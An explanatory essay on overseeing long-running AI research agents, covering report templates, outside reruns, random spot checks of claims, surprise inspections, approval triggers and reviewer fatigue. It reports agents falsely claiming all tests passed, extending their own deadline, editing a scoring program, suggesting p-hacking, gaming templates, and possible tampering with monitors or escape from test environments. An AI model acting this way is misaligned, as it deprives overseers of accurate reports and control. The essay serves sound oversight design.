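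Where possible, the facts in this part should come from sources other than the agents' own notes. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five projects in which agents chose the question and wrote a paper. In three of them, after software had condensed the agent's conversation to save space, the agent mistook an old message for a new one and extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds. The researchers therefore took all times from a separate management record. An error of four minutes hardly matters, but the same confusion about how many times an agent had repeated an experiment could change a conclusion.

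A separate author should then write a few sentences giving the best case against the page's main conclusion. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the agents' AI reviews of their own papers raised many of the problems that expert reviewers later raised, but the agents did not deal with them creatively. An outside author has less reason than the agents to add a caveat and move on.

Whoever writes the case against needs the logs, since the AI auditor tested by Luo and colleagues did no better than chance when it had only the finished paper. The timing of the review matters too. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a system for automated research, turns its AI reviewer off while the agents explore a dataset and on when they test specific hypotheses. It also writes new instructions for the reviewer at the start of each project, so that the reviewer of a medical study, for example, asks detailed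 questions about cause and effect. This seems sensible, but the reviewer works from the agents' cumulative report and could miss whatever they left out. No experiment in this field has compared decisions made with and without a written case against, so the evidence for including one is weak.

### Incidents, permissions and unchecked claims

The seventh part lists incidents, such as tampering with a test or a monitor, and any change in what the agents may do without approval. It should appear even when there is nothing to report, because Boeing's directors allegedly heard about safety only when managers chose to raise it. A report of "no incidents" should also state how many planted faults the monitor caught. The evidence comes from disasters and company disclosures, which show that such information can go missing but not how often including this part in every report would prevent harm.

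The last part states what nobody checked. *ACORN* (Kyrychenko and Roozenbeek, 2026), a checklist for scientists who use AI agents, could supply much of it. Its 17 core items and five optional ones cover who made each decision, where the human disagreed with the agent, how far people verified the output and whether they registered a plan. The agent drafts the answers from the project's conversation history, and the human corrects and approves them. This saves time, but the history can't show whether a researcher really read the code. The checklist is at version 0.1.0, and nobody has yet shown that it improves research.

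Software could find some unchecked claims. In one session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined, the agent reported that all tests had passed, but the log showed only text searches through the test files. The page could flag any such claim that has no matching check in the log.

### The corrected first page

Suppose another team reruns the settings of run 143 five times. The average is 70.3%, with a standard error of 0.45 points (the 1-point standard deviation of a single run divided by √5). The first page could then look like this:

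| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Decision | Should we build the setting from run 143 into the next large model? Should we extend the project by 90 days? Without a reply by Friday, the agents will start no new runs. |
| Promises in the plan | "Test the best method on a second set of questions." The agents have not done this. |
| Full count | 200 runs in 12 lines of work. The agents abandoned nine lines, five of them after fewer than five runs. 104 runs beat the baseline, and coin tosses would give about 100. |
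| Headline result | Run 143 scored 72.4%, the best of 200 runs. The best of 200 worthless runs would average 72.7%. Five fresh runs by another team averaged 70.3% (standard error 0.45), against a baseline of 70.0%. |
| Failures and changes of plan | The agents dropped work on the order of the training data after three runs, too few to detect a gain below about 1.6 points reliably. They edited the scoring program in week 5. |
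| Case against, by a reviewer from another team | Run 143 was probably lucky. Run 87 matched the baseline in half the computing time, and nobody has repeated it. |
| Incidents and permissions | The monitor flagged no tampering. It caught 17 of 20 planted faults. Since week 4, the agents have started runs without a researcher's approval. |
| Not checked | The edited scoring program, and whether test questions leaked into the training data. |

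The gain has shrunk from 2.7 points to 0.3, with a 95% margin of error from a loss of 0.6 to a gain of 1.2. Five runs would average 70.3% or less only about 6% of the time if the setting added 1 point, and 70.3% or more about a quarter of the time if it did nothing.

The director now declines to build the setting into the large model. A half-point gain is still possible, but detecting one reliably would take about 32 runs, and the company wouldn't adopt a method for half a point anyway. The director instead pays for ten repeats of run 87 and asks someone outside the project to check the scoring program first, because every score since week 5 may depend on it. The director postpones the decision on the 90-day extension until those results are in.

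The same page could also have supported adoption. If the five fresh runs had averaged 71.6%, the gain would have been more than three standard errors above zero and probably above the 1-point requirement. The director could then have approved the method once someone had checked the scoring program and run the promised second test.

### From the first page to the log

A longer report should follow the first page, and the complete run log should come after that. Different people and programs should write them, as this table shows.

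| Layer | Contents | Writer |
|---|---|---|
| First page | The eight parts | Software copies the promises, counts and scores. The outside checker reports the reruns and unchecked claims, and a separate reviewer writes the case against. Whoever runs the monitor reports incidents. The supervising researcher sets out the decision and signs the page. |
| Detail, about ten pages | Each line of work, its results and why it ended, with a run label on every number | The agents |
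| Run log | Settings, code, output and time of every run | Software, in a form the agents can't edit |

The agents write most of the detailed report but very little of the page on which the director bases a decision.

A dashboard can make the log easier to use. For *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and engineers who leave agents to work for anywhere from a few minutes to more than 19 hours. All of them had trouble reconstructing what an agent had decided and why. One discovered by accident that an agent had limited a sample to 20 instead of 2,000.

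The team then built Atlas, which displays a finished run as a tree. The research goal is at the root, and the branches show which directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, and why. Fourteen researchers each reviewed one run in Atlas and another in an ordinary chat window with a file viewer. They gave Atlas a median rating of 6.0 for understanding the agent's decisions, compared with 3.8 for the chat window, and most found reviewing in Atlas less demanding. The chat window contained the same information about abandoned directions, but participants often missed it. Eight participants used the abandoned directions in Atlas as a list of things to try next. A director who sees nine abandoned directions on a tree could similarly ask why five of them ended so soon.

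These ratings reflect how well people felt they understood a run. Suh and colleagues did not measure how many errors people found. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) did measure this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. Twelve people checked answers from a web-browsing agent with a new display that listed each task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster than with the standard display and were more confident that the agent was right when they missed an error, but their overall accuracy hardly changed.

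In an earlier experiment by the same team, people recognised 65% of wrong answers when they saw a list of requirements and assumptions, but only 39% when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps. Many accepted a wrong answer because the steps looked reasonable. The tasks differed between displays and the experiment had only 12 participants, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, a dashboard for the director should probably put assumptions such as "one set of test questions is enough" above a diagram of the work. The dashboard should not replace any of the outside checks.

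### Fixed reviews, surprise checks and triggers

A company needs scheduled reviews to gather information and, as Varas and colleagues found, random inspections to maintain effort. The director could keep the quarterly review and have a monitoring committee look at the project about every 20 days, or every 44 runs if the agents speed up.

For the surprise checks, someone outside the project would pick a line of work at random, read its code and logs, and redo part of the analysis. If each week has a one in six chance of a check, a quarter will have about two on average, and about one quarter in eleven will have none. The supervising researcher can't safely relax after a check, because the chance is the same the following week.

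Some events should be reported immediately, not held until the next review. These could include tampering with a test, an escape from the test environment, or the withdrawal of a claim the director has already relied on. Software should send the report where possible, so that nobody has to decide whether the news is bad enough to report.

Other events should need approval beforehand. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that people should focus their attention before changes that are consequential and hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, or when an action affects people other than the one who delegated the work. In the example project, the agents could be required to get permission before editing the scoring program or deleting raw data, but not before starting an ordinary run. The same paper warns that constant requests for approval lead to fatigue and superficial consent, so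 the list should be short.

### How many claims to check

The outside checker should always check the headline result, then check other claims drawn at random from the detailed report. A claim here means a number, a comparison or a statement that the agents did something, such as "we repeated this ten times". Software should draw the sample after the agents submit the report, so that they can't know in advance which other claims will be checked.

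If 5% of the claims are wrong, a randomly chosen claim has a 95% chance of being correct. The chance that n random checks find no errors is therefore about 0.95ⁿ, and the chance that they find at least one is about 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Random checks | Chance of finding an error if 5% of claims are wrong | If 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 59 | 95% | 45% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

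The formula assumes that the report has a great many claims and that the checker recognises every error. In a report with 100 claims, five of them wrong, 20 checks have a 68% chance of finding an error, and 45 are enough for a 95% chance. In a very large report with the same error rate, a checker who recognises only four in five errors has a 56% chance of finding one in 20 checks and needs 74 checks to reach 95%.

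At 20 minutes each, 20 checks take nearly seven hours and 59 take about 20 hours. A director who doesn't have time for 59 checks every quarter could do 20 and combine the results, reaching 60 after three quarters. This works only if the error rate stays about the same, so the count should start again when the company changes its agents.

One error in 20 checks is a 5% error rate in the sample, but the rate across the whole report could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%. If the error could affect the director's decision, the checker should examine another 40 claims before the director makes it.

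### Box-ticking, gaming and cost

Meta's experience gives some support both to using a template and to the objection that templates soon become a formality. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps the company's staff analyse A/B tests, which compare versions of a product by showing them to different users. When the agent wrote reports freely, their structure varied and omissions were hard to see, especially in reports that ran on a schedule with nobody watching. Meta's software now blocks a report unless every section has content and every table and figure traces back to the output of analysis code.

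In a comparison on the three most common kinds of report, this made repeated reports more alike. That helps a reader compare two quarters, but Meta did not test whether the reports were more accurate or led to better decisions. When the agent answered forum questions with no template and no results to cite, an AI judge found its answers correct noticeably less often. Daley and colleagues consider this difference the clearest evidence that the constraints work, though the forum questions may also have been harder.

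A program that checks only for empty boxes would accept a useless entry such as "Failures: none of note." Software should therefore fill in whatever it can from the log, and the outside checker should treat a vague answer as missing and reject it. The director could also add one new question each quarter, such as "Which result would you least like us to repeat?"

Agents may also learn to fill in the template without doing honest work. Meta found that its agent sometimes suggested p-hacking, such as removing days with unfavourable results. Some of the pressure came from people, including one who asked the agent to look for valid reasons to drop a date that stood in the way of a significant result. Requiring a reason for every exclusion wouldn't stop this, because the agent would supply one. Meta now audits finished sessions for searches across measures or time periods and for exclusions made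 after someone has seen the results.

The same approach would suit research reports. The template can be public, but the company should keep secret what the checks cover. It should also keep at least some of the check results out of training, or the agents may learn to write whatever passes.

The third objection is cost. In the example project, 20 spot checks would take about seven hours, the case against would take a day, and two surprise checks would take two more days. That is about 31 hours, or roughly $4,000 of staff time. If the project costs $2,000 a day, the five reruns add about $4,500. The total is a little under 5% of the project's $180,000, not counting the committee's meetings. Spending that much would be excessive for a $10,000 project, where the director could settle for the full count, run labels and one fresh rerun.

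### Closer monitoring and shorter projects

Some people would rather avoid rare review than improve it, for example by monitoring agents continuously. If agents break the scoring program in week 2, someone who reads only quarterly reports finds out after 11 more weeks of worthless scores, while a monitor might stop the agents the same day.

Continuous monitoring doesn't remove the need for a report, because a monitor that watches single actions can't show whether a line of research is worth continuing for another quarter. Somebody also has to tell the director whether the monitor works. *When Agents Act Unwatched* points out that less human supervision moves verification work elsewhere. Someone must set limits before the agents start, the system must keep evidence while they work, and someone must validate the result afterwards.

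The other option is to delegate less at a time, such as one week of work instead of 90 days. Collab365's *Long AI jobs still need human review checkpoints* concludes, from OpenAI's figures on how often people still step in during long tasks, that long jobs need set points where people can correct the direction, verify facts and make the decisions that only they can take responsibility for. Shorter projects also limit how much work the agents can build on a mistake. But very frequent checkpoints use up expert time and may slow the research, as fixed stages slowed Anthropic's agents.

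The choice should depend on the worst that could happen between two reviews. In the example project, the company could lose $180,000 and three months, which may be tolerable. If agents could damage other systems, release something dangerous or corrupt the training of an important model, even an excellent quarterly report would arrive too late. Quarterly reports are also inadequate against deliberate sabotage, since auditors with complete transcripts found only about half of the planted faults in one experiment. For work with these risks, the company should shorten the projects, restrict the agents' permissions or keep people more closely involved.

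### When reviewing weakens the reviewer

Keeping people involved may not be enough if their judgement gets worse. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People can't catch every error by looking at finished output, so they have to follow an agent's work as it happens. But agents produce far more than anyone can follow, and their repeated requests for approval wear people out, so people start to take shortcuts, such as trusting a plan because it sounds sensible. They also do less of the work themselves and lose the skill needed to notice mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar "irony of automation" in 1983.

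The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on people's approvals, and tired people approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, the agents will learn to write that way. This would make the next reviewer's job harder, even if nobody intended it.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Mitchell and colleagues draw on decades of automation research and newer studies of people who use AI, but much of the evidence about agents is early findings or users' own accounts. They present the feedback loop as a risk and do not claim to have observed it.

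They answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that people only have to judge the pages a search engine returns, but must authorise an agent's actions. They agree that better tools would help, but say that explanations can create misplaced trust. The experiment in which people became more confident about errors they had missed supports this claim. They also say that no interface alone can fully solve the fatigue of long sessions or a mismatch between what users can do and how the system works. Finally, they reject the idea that better-aligned AI will soon make oversight unnecessary, partly because training on the approvals of inattentive people could reward the behaviour that makes them inattentive.

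Because a director who reviews a project four times a year won't face constant approval requests, the greater danger is loss of skill, both for the director and for the supervising researchers the director relies on. The corrected first page could make this loss worse, because a clear page is easier to approve without thinking.

Several of the paper's remedies would fit a quarterly review. Before opening the report, the director could write down which result would justify another 90 days. The first page should set out the options without the agents' recommendation, and the director would see that recommendation only after recording their own view. Supervising researchers could redo one analysis a month without AI help. Nobody whose bonus depends on the project should review it.

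The company could also plant a known error in the detailed report and see whether the reviewers find it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses such errors should take a break, change tasks or get more training. They also warn that measuring reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the results in performance evaluations. The planted error would have to be unable to change the director's real decision, and whoever planted it should tell the director about it beforehand.
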